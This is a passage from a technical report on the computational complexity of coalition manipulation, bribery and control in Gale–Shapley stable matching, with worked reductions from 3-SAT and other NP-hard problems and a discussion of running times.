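| 2 | a₂ to A₂ | A₂ holds a₂ |
| 3 | a₃ to A₂ | A₂ takes a₃ and rejects a₂ |
| 4 | a₂ to A₁ | A₁ takes a₂ and rejects a₁ |
| 5 | a₁ to A₂ | A₂ takes a₁ and rejects a₃ |
| 6 | a₃ to A₃ | A₃ holds a₃ |
| 7 | b₁ to B₁ | B₁ holds b₁ |
| 8 | b₂ to B₂ | B₂ holds b₂ |
| 9 | b₃ to B₂ | B₂ takes b₃ and rejects b₂ |
| 10 | b₂ to B₁ | B₁ takes b₂ and rejects b₁ |
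| 11 | b₁ to B₂ | B₂ keeps b₃ and rejects b₁ |
| 12 | b₁ to A₃ | A₃ takes b₁ and rejects a₃ |
| 13 | l to L | L holds l |
| 14 | r to R | R holds r |
| 15 | a₃ to L | L takes a₃ and rejects l |
| 16 | l to R | R takes l and rejects r |
| 17 | r to L | L takes r and rejects a₃ |
| 18 | a₃ to B₂ | B₂ takes a₃ and rejects b₃ |
| 19 | b₃ to B₃ | B₃ holds b₃ |

The final matching is A₁–a₂, A₂–a₁, A₃–b₁, B₁–b₂, B₂–a₃, B₃–b₃, L–r, R–l. A₂ has moved from her third choice to her second, B₂ from her third to her first, and R from her second to her first.

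The lie at proposal 11 is the one that matters for the clause. B₂ truly prefers b₁ to b₃, so by lying she gives up an immediate gain. But b₁ then takes A₃ from a₃, who proposes to L and only then to B₂.

The two women could also choose the lists that set x to false. A₂ would then get b₃ and B₂ would get b₁, so both would gain. But the clause doesn't contain ¬x, so b₃ would go from B₃ to A₂ without proposing to L, and R would keep r.

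### Adding the clause ¬x

The formula (x) ∧ (¬x) is unsatisfiable. Its market has ten people on each side and four manipulators, A₂, B₂, R₁ and R₂. The first clause gadget is unchanged. In the second, L₂ ranks r₂, then b₃, then l₂, and b₃'s list becomes B₂, B₃, L₂, A₂.

If A₂ and B₂ both gain and the outcome is truly stable, there are four combinations to consider.

| A₂ has | B₂ has | R₁ has | R₂ has | Result |
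|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ | r₁ | r₂ | Neither R₁ nor R₂ gains |
| a₁ | a₃ | l₁ | r₂ | R₂ does not gain |
| b₃ | b₁ | r₁ | l₂ | R₁ does not gain |
| b₃ | a₃ | l₁ | l₂ | All four would gain, but no permutations produce this |

The last row describes a truly stable matching in which all ten women have their first choice. To reach it, every woman would have to receive at least two proposals, but with complete lists at least one woman must receive exactly one. So none of the four manipulators' roughly 1.7 × 10²⁶ combinations of lists can produce this matching.

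This market has only one variable, so we can count proposals over all the women. With more variables, some women in other gadgets receive only one proposal, so counting over the whole market no longer gives a contradiction. The general proof therefore counts within a single variable gadget, which requires showing that no outside man enters it.

### Outcomes that are not truly stable

So far, both directions have assumed that the outcome is truly stable. Without that assumption, a man might continue into the unspecified part of his list, propose to L or R, and start the exchange in a clause with no true literal.

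Dropping the requirement of true stability can change the answer in other markets. In the five-by-five market above, w₁ and w₃ can both gain, but only in an outcome that isn't truly stable. The 2018 conference paper by Deng and colleagues states the NP-completeness theorem without requiring true stability, but the proof in an earlier version of their full paper covers only truly stable outcomes.

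The newest version by Deng and colleagues closes this gap with one more lemma. In the markets built from formulas, any outcome in which every manipulator gains is stable under the true preferences. Suppose such an outcome had a blocking pair. Honest women never reject a man they prefer to their final partner, so the woman in the pair must be a manipulator who did.

She can't be one of the women R, who gain only by getting their first choice. If she is A₂, she must end up with a₁, because her only other way to gain is to get b₃, her favourite. The man she turned down must then be b₃. But b₃ proposes to B₃ before he proposes to A₂, and B₃ is honest and rejects him only for a₁. So a₁ proposed to B₃, which he does only after A₂ has rejected him. A man never proposes again to a woman who has rejected him, so A₂ can't end up with a₁. The same argument with the letters swapped covers B₂.

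The theorem therefore holds whether or not the outcome has to be truly stable.

The lemma needs every manipulator to gain. When A₂ and B₂ both try for their favourites in the variable gadget, neither gains, and A₂ ends up with a₃ while a₁ has B₃. This outcome isn't stable under the true preferences, because A₂ and a₁ would both rather be together.

The proof also depends on complete lists. Shen and colleagues proved that when coalition members may submit any list, complete or not, the equilibrium outcome is unique, so there is no choice between outcomes that could represent a variable. In the ten-by-ten market, all four manipulators would get their first choices by truncating their lists, even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

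### How to check a reduction like this

Most mistakes in a construction of this kind come from stopping a run too early. In the eight-by-eight example, the clause is still unfinished when R gets l at proposal 16, because r has no partner, a₃ is with L, and B₂ is holding b₃, the worst of the four men named on her list. Correcting this takes three more proposals. A complete check follows every rejected man to his next proposal, even if his role in the proof is over, until everyone has a partner.

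Counting the proposals gives a quick test. Each man proposes once to every woman on his list down to his final partner, so the total equals the sum of the partners' positions on the men's lists. In the example, these positions are 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 2 for the six variable men and 2 each for l and r, for a total of 19. Some woman must also have received exactly one proposal, and here B₃ did.

The test for blocking pairs must use the true lists. Every outcome would pass a test against the submitted lists, including the one in which A₂ has a₃ and a₁ has B₃. A quick way to test is to check, for each woman without her true first choice, whether any man she prefers to her partner also prefers her to his. In the eight-by-eight example, only A₂ and B₃ need checking.

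Signs are easy to get wrong because the gadget is symmetrical. The formula (x) is enough to show the sign error noted above, which appears in both full versions of the paper by Deng and colleagues. If A₂ and B₂ follow the proof's instructions for making x true, A₂ gets b₃ and B₂ gets b₁. Nobody visits L, and R doesn't gain, although the assignment satisfies the formula. The lemma about clauses has the same error. According to the lemma, R gains from a clause that contains x if A₂ has b₃, but L's printed list contains a₃.

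The theorem still holds, because the lists are correct and the market always has the right yes-or-no answer. A computer test that compared only those answers would never reveal the problem. Finding it requires tracing a particular assignment through to the women's partners. The 2018 paper leaves out the construction, so we can't use it to determine which labelling the three researchers intended.

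## Reductions for other manipulation questions

The reduction that builds a market from a 3-SAT formula proves that deciding whether every member of a coalition can gain is hard. With small changes to the market, it also proves that deciding whether a coalition has a plan that none of its subgroups would break is hard, as is counting the coalition's successful plans. Reductions for questions about votes inside a team or interference from outside need to start from different problems.

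### Plans that no subgroup would break

A set of reported lists is a Nash equilibrium if no manipulator can get a better man by changing her list alone. It is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is also no group of manipulators who can all get better men by changing their lists together. A super-strong equilibrium also rules out changes that help some members of the group and hurt none. Subgroups matter in practice. For example, Deng and colleagues report that Fudan and Nankai universities left one of the Chinese leagues in 2012, both saying they had been unable to recruit the students they wanted.

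Every coalition has a Nash equilibrium, because the small lies that produce a Pareto-optimal matching form one. A strong equilibrium may not exist. The five-by-five market above, with w₁ and w₃ as the coalition, is an example. Any Nash equilibrium there must lead to a truly stable matching, for the same reason that a single woman's best lie does. The market has three truly stable matchings:

| w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | Can w₁ and w₃ reach it? |
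|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | m₅ | Yes, by honest reports |
| m₅ | m₁ | m₃ | m₄ | m₂ | No |
| m₃ | m₅ | m₁ | m₄ | m₂ | No |

In the suitor graph of the second matching, the arrows w₁ → m₅ → w₅ → m₂ → w₂ → m₁ → w₁ form a loop that no arrow enters from outside. Under the third matching, every woman would receive at least two proposals. The honest matching is therefore the only one that a Nash equilibrium can produce. But it is not a strong equilibrium, because w₁ and w₃ can together leave it for m₅ and m₁ respectively.

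Deng and colleagues turn this example into a hardness proof by adding a copy of the market to every clause. The man l connects the copy to the clause gadget. His list changes from L, R to L, w₁, w₂, R, where w₁ and w₂ belong to the copy. Both women rank him third, below m₃ and m₅. The coalition consists of A₂ and B₂ from each variable gadget and w₁ and w₃ from each copy. R now reports honestly. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives 6n + 7m people on each side and 2n + 2m manipulators.

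If no visitor comes to L, then l stays with her and the copy is cut off from the rest of the market. It then has no strong equilibrium, so neither does the whole market. If a visitor does come, L rejects l, who sets off the following proposals when w₁ and w₃ are honest:

| | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l to w₁ | w₁ takes l and rejects m₁ |
| 2 | m₁ to w₅ | w₅ keeps m₅ |
| 3 | m₁ to w₂ | w₂ takes m₁ and rejects m₂ |
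| 4 | m₂ to w₃ | w₃ keeps m₃ |
| 5 | m₂ to w₅ | w₅ takes m₂ and rejects m₅ |
| 6 | m₅ to w₁ | w₁ takes m₅ and rejects l |
| 7 | l to w₂ | w₂ takes l and rejects m₁ |
| 8 | m₁ to w₃ | w₃ takes m₁ and rejects m₃ |
| 9 | m₃ to w₁ | w₁ takes m₃ and rejects m₅ |
| 10 | m₅ to w₄ | w₄ keeps m₄ |
| 11 | m₅ to w₂ | w₂ takes m₅ and rejects l |
| 12 | l to R | R takes l and rejects r |
| 13 | r to L | L takes r and rejects the visitor |

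Every woman in the copy now has her first choice, so w₁ and w₃ cannot do any better. The visitor continues down his list as before.

Suppose the formula is satisfiable. A₂ and B₂ in each gadget use the lists given earlier for a satisfying assignment, and w₁ and w₃ report honestly. The only manipulators without their first choice are then one woman in each variable gadget. If some group could improve on this without hurting any of its members, Gonczarowski and Friedgut's theorem implies that no other woman would lose either. All the women who have their first choice would keep him, so in some gadget A₂ and B₂ would both have their favourites. No permutations can produce that outcome. Conversely, a strong equilibrium requires a visitor in every clause, and reading off the variables from the partners of A₂ and B₂ gives a satisfying assignment. (The printed proof repeats the sign error of the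 main reduction, again without affecting the theorem.)

Deciding whether a strong or a super-strong equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard. Deng and colleagues don't claim that the problem is NP-complete. The natural certificate is the set of reported lists, but verifying it would require ruling out every possible change by every subgroup.

The answer changes if deviating groups must reach a matching that is stable under the true preferences. Deng and colleagues prove that the outcomes of super-strong equilibria are then exactly the Pareto-optimal matchings, so an equilibrium always exists and the algorithm for weak gains finds one. The proof resembles the earlier one for a member who changes her list alone. In the five-by-five market, honest reports are now a strong equilibrium, because the only joint misreport that benefits the group leads to a matching that m₃ and w₁ would block.

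### Counting successful plans

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP question. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and every other problem in #P reduces to it. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, Irving and Leather proved in 1986 that counting the stable matchings of a market is #P-complete, although the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds one quickly.

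A reduction between decision problems only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer. The simplest way to prove that a counting problem is hard is to use a parsimonious reduction, which also preserves the number of solutions. The reduction from a formula to a market is not quite parsimonious if we count every matching that gives the coalition a strict gain, because A₂ and B₂ in each variable gadget can both get their second choices, which corresponds to neither true nor false.

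The formula (x ∨ y) has three satisfying assignments. Each variable gadget has three possible states, and at least one of the two gadgets must be in the state "true". That leaves 9 − 4 = 5 successful matchings, two more than the number of satisfying assignments. In the two extra matchings, one variable is true and the other has no value.

Deng and colleagues remove these extra matchings by counting only the Pareto-optimal ones. As shown earlier, a Pareto-optimal strict gain gives every variable a value, and with those values set, the lists determine everyone's partner. Satisfying assignments therefore correspond one to one with Pareto-optimal strict gains, so counting these gains is #P-hard. The problem is also in #P, and hence #P-complete, because the algorithm for weak gains can quickly check whether a matching is Pareto-optimal.

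The theorem counts matchings, not sets of false lists. This matters because a woman can reorder the men who never propose to her without changing the matching, so many different lists produce the same one.

### Targets that name only some of the pairs

The suitor graph can be used to test quickly whether a coalition can produce a given complete matching. Kobayashi and Matsui also studied the case where only some of the pairs are specified. Given the men's lists and the required pairs, the problem is to decide whether the algorithm's output can contain those pairs when all the women may submit any complete lists. The women have no true preferences in this problem, so we can't evaluate whether they gain from misreporting or whether the matching is stable under true preferences.

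Kobayashi and Matsui proved that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from SAT, which is like 3-SAT but allows clauses of any length. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a market with 3n + 2m people on each side and n + 2m required pairs. Gupta and Roy (2016), in *Stable Matching Games*, point out that the same reduction works from 3-SAT.

A slightly smaller construction that reuses the clause gadget shows where the difficulty comes from. Each variable x has two men, p and q, and two women, U and V. The market as a whole has one extra couple, z and Z.

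| Man | His list |
|---|---|
| p | U, *clause women for x*, V, Z, … |
| q | U, *clause women for ¬x*, V, Z, … |
| z | the V of every variable, then Z, … |
| l | L, R, … |
| r | R, L, … |

The required pairs are z–Z and, in every clause, l–R and r–L. The target says nothing about p, q, U and V.

Both p and q propose to U first, and only one of them can stay with her. If the other ends up with V, he visits the clause women for his literal before reaching V. We read x as true if p has V and as false if q has V. As before, each clause needs a visitor, because without one l and r stay with their first choices and the required pairs never form.

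The woman Z keeps the men from proposing further down their lists. Whatever partners the target leaves open, each U receives proposals from both p and q, each V from z and her own partner, and each L and R from both l and r. With complete lists, at least one woman must receive exactly one proposal, and only Z can be that woman. If some p or q went past V, he would propose to Z next and give her a second proposal, so none of them can go past V. Therefore, in each variable, exactly one of p and q makes his visits.

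If the formula is satisfiable, the women can produce the target, as the suitor graph shows. Its arrows run from the source s to Z, then to z, then to every V. From each V they lead to her partner, who has arrows to U and to the clause women he visits. The market has 2n + 2m + 1 people on each side.

The formula (x) gives five people on each side. The women succeed if U ranks q first and p second, V ranks p first and z second, L ranks r first and p second, R ranks l first and r second, and Z ranks z first. If U ranks p above q instead, q goes directly from U to V, and nobody visits L.

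So in this construction U's list determines the value of x. If U's list is part of the instance, the value is already fixed and there is nothing left to search for. Kobayashi and Matsui proved that this is true in general. If the women without required partners have fixed lists, and only the women with required partners may choose theirs, the problem is in P. Only one way of completing the target can work, for the following reasons:

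1. The men and women without required partners must be matched stably among themselves, under the women's fixed lists.
2. Each of these women must prefer her partner to every man who likes her better than the partner the target gives him. Such a man will propose to her, and she has to reject him.
3. If two completions satisfy both conditions, so does the one that gives each of these women the worse of her two partners. There is therefore a single completion that is worst for all of them. Since the men propose, the algorithm can produce only that one.

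An algorithm can use rotations to find this completion quickly, then use the suitor graph to test the complete matching. When the lists are free, it may have to test up to (n − k)! completions, where n is the number of people on each side and k is the number of required pairs. Gupta and Roy found a faster search, but it still takes exponential time.

The easy version also helps explain why strict gain is hard. Suppose a coalition has already decided which man each member should get, and everyone else is honest. This is a partial target with fixed lists for the other women, so finding suitable false lists takes polynomial time. The hard part is deciding which men to aim for.

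### Procedures designed to be hard to manipulate

The theorems so far concern the Gale–Shapley algorithm, under which a single liar can find her best list quickly. Pini and colleagues built two other procedures that always return a stable matching but are hard for one liar to manipulate.

The simpler procedure is deliberately artificial. It finds the men's favourite stable matching and the women's favourite, then uses the women's lists to choose between them. Most of the women's lists describe a graph, and one woman's list, from her third choice onwards, describes a route through that graph. Call her w₁. If her route is a Hamiltonian path, which visits every vertex exactly once, the procedure returns the women's favourite matching. Otherwise it returns the men's.

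In the market used for the proof, all the men have different first choices, and so do all the women. w₁ gets her second choice in the men's favourite matching and her first choice in the women's favourite. Her true list does not describe a Hamiltonian path, so she gains if and only if she can find one and write it into her list. Deciding whether a graph has such a path is a standard NP-complete problem. The procedure stays fast because it only has to check a path, not find one. Pini and colleagues note that the graph can also be stored in one other woman's list, so the problem remains hard even if w₁ conspires with all the women except that one.

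Their more natural procedure gives the choice between the two matchings to a vote. It treats the men's lists as ballots that rank the women by popularity, and the women's lists as ballots that rank the men. The voting rule is single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to their next remaining choice. The procedure then scores each matching by how well it treats the most popular people:

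1. Go through the women from most to least popular and write down how high each one ranks her partner, with 1 for a first choice. Do the same for the men.
2. Compare the two sequences at the first place where they differ. The one with the larger number there is the score of the matching.
3. Return the matching with the smaller score, comparing the scores in the same way.

The manipulator in the proof is a man, h, who gets his first choice in the matching that is best for the men and his second choice in the one that is best for the women. The procedure returns one of these two matchings, depending on whether woman y or woman w comes first in the vote.

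| Most popular woman | Score of the men's favourite | Score of the women's favourite | h gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1, 2, … | 1, 3, … | First choice |
| w | 2, 1, … | 1, 3, … | Second choice |

The reduction is from exact cover by three-element sets. Given a set of n elements and a collection of three-element subsets, the problem is to decide whether n/3 of the subsets together contain every element. The election has two women for each subset, and h's list determines which of them STV eliminates first. These eliminations select some of the subsets, and y wins exactly if those subsets form a cover. The election comes from Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 proof that STV is hard for even one voter to manipulate.

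The reduction requires many ballots in the election to rank the same woman first, but every man in the market to have a different first choice. Pini and colleagues therefore put a different dummy woman at the top of each extra ballot. The tie-breaking rule eliminates the dummies first, and the ballots then count for the non-dummy women.

This result does not make the Gale–Shapley algorithm hard to manipulate. In the market used in the proof, each man would propose to a different woman, so the algorithm would stop after one round and h would get his first choice without lying. The difficulty comes entirely from the vote between two stable matchings, which the Gale–Shapley algorithm does not include.

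Adding a vote doesn't always make manipulation hard. Pini and colleagues also consider a procedure that chooses between the men's favourite stable matching and the women's favourite. It adds up everyone's rank for their partner in each matching and returns the one with the lower total. A man can try to manipulate it by putting his partner in the men's favourite matching first and his partner in the women's favourite last. If that fails, no other list works. They also describe a class of markets in which one woman can gain under every stable procedure by moving a single man to the bottom of her list. The first market in this report belongs to that class, so a woman can gain there even under the procedure based on STV.

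### Votes inside a team

Voting can also come before the matching, when a participant is a team. In Schmerler, Hazon and Kraus (2022), *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams*, student teams look for a professor to supervise a project. Each team member ranks the professors, and the team combines these rankings by the Borda rule. With k professors, a ballot gives k − 1 points to its first choice, k − 2 to its second and so on down to zero. The totals determine the team's list, which goes into the Gale–Shapley algorithm.

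Some members may vote dishonestly so that their team gets a professor they have agreed on. This can work even if the teams propose, because the theorem that no man can gain by misreporting applies to the team's combined list, and a member's own preferences may differ from that list.

A single dishonest voter can find a suitable ballot in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete for two, whichever side proposes. The proof reduces from Permutation Sum, the problem of deciding, for q whole numbers X₁, …, X_q that add up to q(q + 1), whether there are two orderings σ and π of the numbers 1 to q such that σ(i) + π(i) = Xᵢ for every i.

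When the teams propose, the reduction uses a simple market in which every professor ranks the team first. The team therefore always gets the professor at the top of its combined list, and all the difficulty comes from the vote. In an example with q = 3, X₁ = 3, X₂ = 4 and X₃ = 5, there are six professors, so each ballot gives from 5 points down to 0. The manipulators want professor w*. The table shows each professor's points from the honest voters, where C is a constant, and two dishonest ballots that get the team w*.

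| Professor | Honest points | First ballot | Second ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w* | C | 5 | 5 | C + 10 |
| w₁ | C + 7 | 1 | 2 | C + 10 |
| w₂ | C + 6 | 3 | 1 | C + 10 |
| w₃ | C + 5 | 2 | 3 | C + 10 |
| w₄ | C + 10 | 0 | 0 | C + 10 |
| w₅ | at most C | 4 | 4 | at most C + 8 |

Ties go to w*, so w* only needs to draw level with w₄, which requires both manipulators to rank w* first and w₄ last. Each of the other three rivals can then receive at most Xᵢ more points without beating w*. Together, these rivals must receive at least 1 + 2 + 3 points from each ballot, or 12 in all, and X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is also 12. Each must therefore receive exactly Xᵢ points, which is possible only if the two orderings exist.

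Schmerler and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that comes very close to solving the problem. When the teams propose, it first finds the dangerous professors, who would take the team if the team ranked them above w*. To find them, it runs Gale–Shapley. If the team gets someone it ranks above w*, the algorithm marks that professor as dangerous, moves them to just below w* and runs Gale–Shapley again. Each dishonest voter in turn then ranks w* first, the harmless professors next and the dangerous ones last, with the dangerous professor who has the most points so far at the very bottom.

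If r dishonest voters can succeed with some set of ballots, this method succeeds with r + 1 dishonest voters. Placing the dangerous professors at the bottom keeps their average score as low as possible, and reversing their current order keeps their scores close together. The extra ballot gives w* another k − 1 points, which is enough to put w* above all of them.

If the teams receive proposals instead, the method may need two extra voters. The team then has to rank both the professor it wants and a second professor fairly high, so that it can hold the second professor's proposal until the right one arrives. A manipulator in the suitor graph needs a second man for the same reason.

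The guarantee does not help a coalition that cannot recruit anyone else, but it shows how narrow the hard cases are. If r voters could succeed but the algorithm cannot find out how, it can find a successful manipulation with one or two more voters.

### Interference from outside

Someone outside the market may also want to change its outcome. In terms taken from voting theory, bribery means getting participants to change their lists, and control means adding or removing participants. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021) compared several such actions and aims in *Bribery and Control in Stable Marriage*. One aim is to make a particular man m* and woman w* partners in at least one stable matching. In this setting, people may have incomplete lists or stay single.

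Removing people to achieve this is easy. Call a woman a rival if m* prefers her to w*, and a man a rival if w* prefers him to m*. Each rival who stays in the market must have a partner they like better than m* or w*, or they would block the match. We can find out who needs removing as follows:

1. Take m* and w* out of the market.
2. Cut each rival's list just above m* or w*.
3. Find a stable matching of the people who are left, and remove every rival who is single in it.

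Fewer removals are not enough. Removing one person from a market can free a partner for at most one person who was single, so each removal reduces the number of single rivals by at most one.

Manipulation by adding people is NP-hard. The natural problem to reduce from is Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. The market starts with a man m*, a woman w*, one woman for each vertex, and k(k − 1)/2 other women called blockers. The man m* prefers every blocker to w*. The outsider may add up to k + k(k − 1)/2 men from a pool containing one man for each vertex and one for each edge.

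- Each edge man ranks the women of his edge's two endpoints first, then the blockers.
- Each vertex woman ranks her own vertex man first, then the men of the edges that meet at her vertex.
- Each blocker ranks all the edge men above m* and accepts nobody else.
- w* accepts only m*.

To keep the blockers away from m*, the outsider needs a different edge man for each of them. An edge man settles for a blocker only if the women at both ends of his edge have someone they prefer. The blockers use up k(k − 1)/2 of the added men, which leaves k men to occupy vertex women. So the k(k − 1)/2 chosen edges have at most k endpoints. That is the most edges k vertices can have, so the vertices must form a clique. Conversely, if the graph has a k-clique, adding its vertex men and edge men works.

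Making one particular complete matching stable by bribery is a vertex cover problem if each person costs the same to bribe and may reorder their whole list. A bribed person can rank their target partner first, which removes them from every blocking pair. The cheapest solution is therefore to bribe the smallest group that includes at least one member of every blocking pair. If people are vertices and blocking pairs are edges, this group is a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time in a market of men and women because every blocking pair has one person from each side.

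Kristóf Bérczi, Gergely Csáji and Tamás Király studied how to make a given matching stable while changing the preference lists as little as possible, measured by the total number of places that names move up or down. For two-sided matching, they found a polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is harder for stable roommates, where there is only one group and any two people may be paired, because blocking pairs can then form any graph. For roommates, they found an algorithm whose total change is at most twice the minimum, and they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

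Turning a graph into a roommates market shows the link to vertex cover. Each vertex becomes a person v with a target partner v′, who ranks v first. Person v ranks their neighbours in the graph first, then a long block of N other people, then v′. The people in the block all have partners they rank first, so they never want to leave. The blocking pairs of the target matching are then exactly the edges of the graph.

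To stop even one of these pairs from blocking, one member has to rank their partner above the other member, which means moving names past the whole block, by at least 2(N + 1) places. Once v has made that change, extending it to move v′ above all d neighbours brings the total to only 2(N + d) places. If N is much larger than d, the smallest change is therefore about 2N places for each vertex in the smallest vertex cover. An algorithm that always came within a factor of, say, 1.9 of the smallest change would approximate vertex cover almost equally well.

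The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that, if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can approximate vertex cover within a constant factor below 2 unless P equals NP. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. With that proof, the bound for roommates depends only on P ≠ NP, and the factor of 2 that Bérczi, Csáji and Király achieve is essentially the best possible.

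### Choosing a source problem

A good source problem already contains the kind of choice the manipulator faces. Otherwise the gadgets have to create that choice, and they become large and hard to check.

| What has to be chosen | Source problem to try |
|---|---|
| One of two options in many places, where each requirement can be met in several ways | 3-SAT |
| The order of one long list | Hamiltonian path |
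| A few sets that together cover everything | Exact cover |
| Points that must add up exactly | Permutation Sum |
| A limited number of additions that must fit together | Clique |
| One side of each conflict, at the lowest cost | Vertex cover |

When designing a reduction, it helps to look for the step that the easy algorithms cannot handle. For strict gain, finding the false preference lists is easy once the coalition has chosen its partners, so the gadgets should encode the choice of partners. In the team problem, the matching step is easy, so Schmerler and colleagues could make the market trivial and build the whole reduction in the vote.

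The source problem must also stay hard when restricted to the instances that the gadgets can encode. Vertex cover doesn't help prove that bribery is hard in a two-sided market, because such a market produces only bipartite graphs, on which vertex cover is easy. If each clause gadget had room for only two literals, we could encode only 2-SAT formulas, whose satisfiability can be decided quickly. Counting their satisfying assignments is still #P-complete, though, so the smaller gadget would be enough for a counting theorem.

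## How long the search for a manipulation takes

An NP-hardness proof doesn't give a running time. Unless P equals NP, the theorem about strict gain rules out an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time, but it doesn't show that the search must take exponential time. For example, in a market with N people on each side, a method that takes N to the power log₂N steps isn't polynomial, but for N = 1,000 it needs about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for a method that takes 2ᴺ. How long a coalition would have to search depends on its size, the best algorithm available and the market.

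### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

A closely related question was settled a week earlier. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof by the AI company Anthropic that a standard formula, the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP.

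The proof also illustrates the gap between "not polynomial" and "exponential". Its lower bound is roughly n to the power (log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. But if we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the bound is only n³ when n is 2²⁷, about 134 million.

A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore make the theorem about strict gain unconditional, but the running time would remain almost as uncertain as before. Even a proof that P = NP might not help a coalition, because a polynomial-time algorithm could take N¹⁰⁰ steps and be too slow to use.

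### Small coalitions

A coalition of fixed size k can search in polynomial time for a manipulation that produces a truly stable matching. Deng and colleagues proved that if a coalition can reach such a matching, it can also do so with each member moving at most one man up her true list. The man in place j can move to any of the j − 1 places above him, so each woman has N(N − 1)/2 such lies plus her honest list, or fewer than N² reports. The coalition therefore has fewer than N²ᵏ combinations to try, and testing each one takes about N² steps.

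With 100 people on each side, N²ᵏ is 10⁸ for two women and 10⁴⁰ for ten. The exact counts are a little lower:

| Members | Combinations of reports | Time at 100,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,951 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 24.5 million | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 8.8 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ years |

Without the theorem, even one woman would have 100! lists to consider, about 10¹⁵⁸.

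The coalition can shorten the search by first choosing which man each member should get, then looking for lists that produce those matches. The second step takes polynomial time, even if no such lists exist. Ten women can choose ten different men out of 100 in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways, which is still too many to test. But each woman only has to consider the men she prefers to the partner she would get under honest reports. If each of the ten would get her fourth choice, she has three men to consider, and there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a computer can test. So the search is short for a coalition whose members already do fairly well, even in a large market.

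The markets in the hardness proof are difficult because the coalition is large. In each variable's gadget, A₂ and B₂ can each hope for only two men and R for only one, which makes four combinations. But a formula with 100 variables has 100 such gadgets, and therefore 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

The proof requires these large coalitions. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m manipulators, so if we capped the coalition at ten, only a few different formulas would fit, and we could look up their answers in a table. The NP-completeness theorem therefore does not apply to a coalition of ten universities in a market of thousands.

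It also leaves open whether k has to be in the exponent of N. An algorithm that took 2ᵏ × N⁶ steps would need about 10¹⁵ steps for ten women and N = 100, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of computing. Such an algorithm would be compatible with P ≠ NP, because its running time is still exponential when k grows in proportion to N.

### An exponential algorithm for partial targets

Gupta and Roy studied how fast the problem of partial targets, where only some of the pairs are specified, can be solved. The problem is NP-complete. Trying every set of lists for the women takes about (N!)ᴺ runs. Using the suitor graph to check every way of completing the matching takes up to N! tests. Gupta and Roy reduced the running time to 2ᴼ⁽ᴺ⁾, or at most cᴺ for some constant c.

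Their idea is to put all the possible suitor graphs into one. This universal suitor graph has N copies of each man, one for every woman he might end up with. The copy of m that belongs to w has an arrow from w, and arrows to all the women m prefers to w. Copies that contradict a required pair are left out. A matching is reachable if its suitor graph contains a tree that starts at s and includes everyone, so the algorithm looks for such a tree in the universal graph:

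1. Guess which women have an arrow from s, meaning that they receive only one proposal. There are 2ᴺ possibilities.
2. Guess the shape of the tree, without deciding who sits where. A tree with 2N + 1 vertices has about 2.956²ᴺ⁺¹ possible shapes.
3. Look for that shape in the universal graph. Every woman has her own colour and all the copies of one man share a colour. The tree may use each colour only once, so it can't match a man twice. This takes about 2²ᴺ⁺³ steps.

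The saving comes from the second step, because there are far fewer shapes than ways to assign people to them. The product of the three numbers is about 70ᴺ, ignoring constant and polynomial factors.

For a market of any practical size, the new algorithm is slower than the cruder method. With ten people on each side, the cruder method's N! is 3.6 million and the new algorithm's 70ᴺ is almost 3 × 10¹⁸. The new algorithm becomes faster only when N reaches about 190, where both numbers are around 10³⁵⁰. Its value is theoretical, because it shows that the search doesn't need factorial time.

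### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gupta and Roy also argued that no algorithm could improve on 2ᴼ⁽ᴺ⁾ except by lowering the constant in the exponent. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. This rules out 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, where the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

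Their argument depends on the size of the reduction. Kobayashi and Matsui's markets have 3n + 2m people on each side, so market size grows linearly with the formula. An algorithm that solved partial targets in 2ᵒ⁽ᴺ⁾ time would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ time, which the hypothesis was also known to rule out. If the market had grown with the square of the formula, the same argument would have ruled out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √N. For an NP-hardness proof, any polynomial size is enough.

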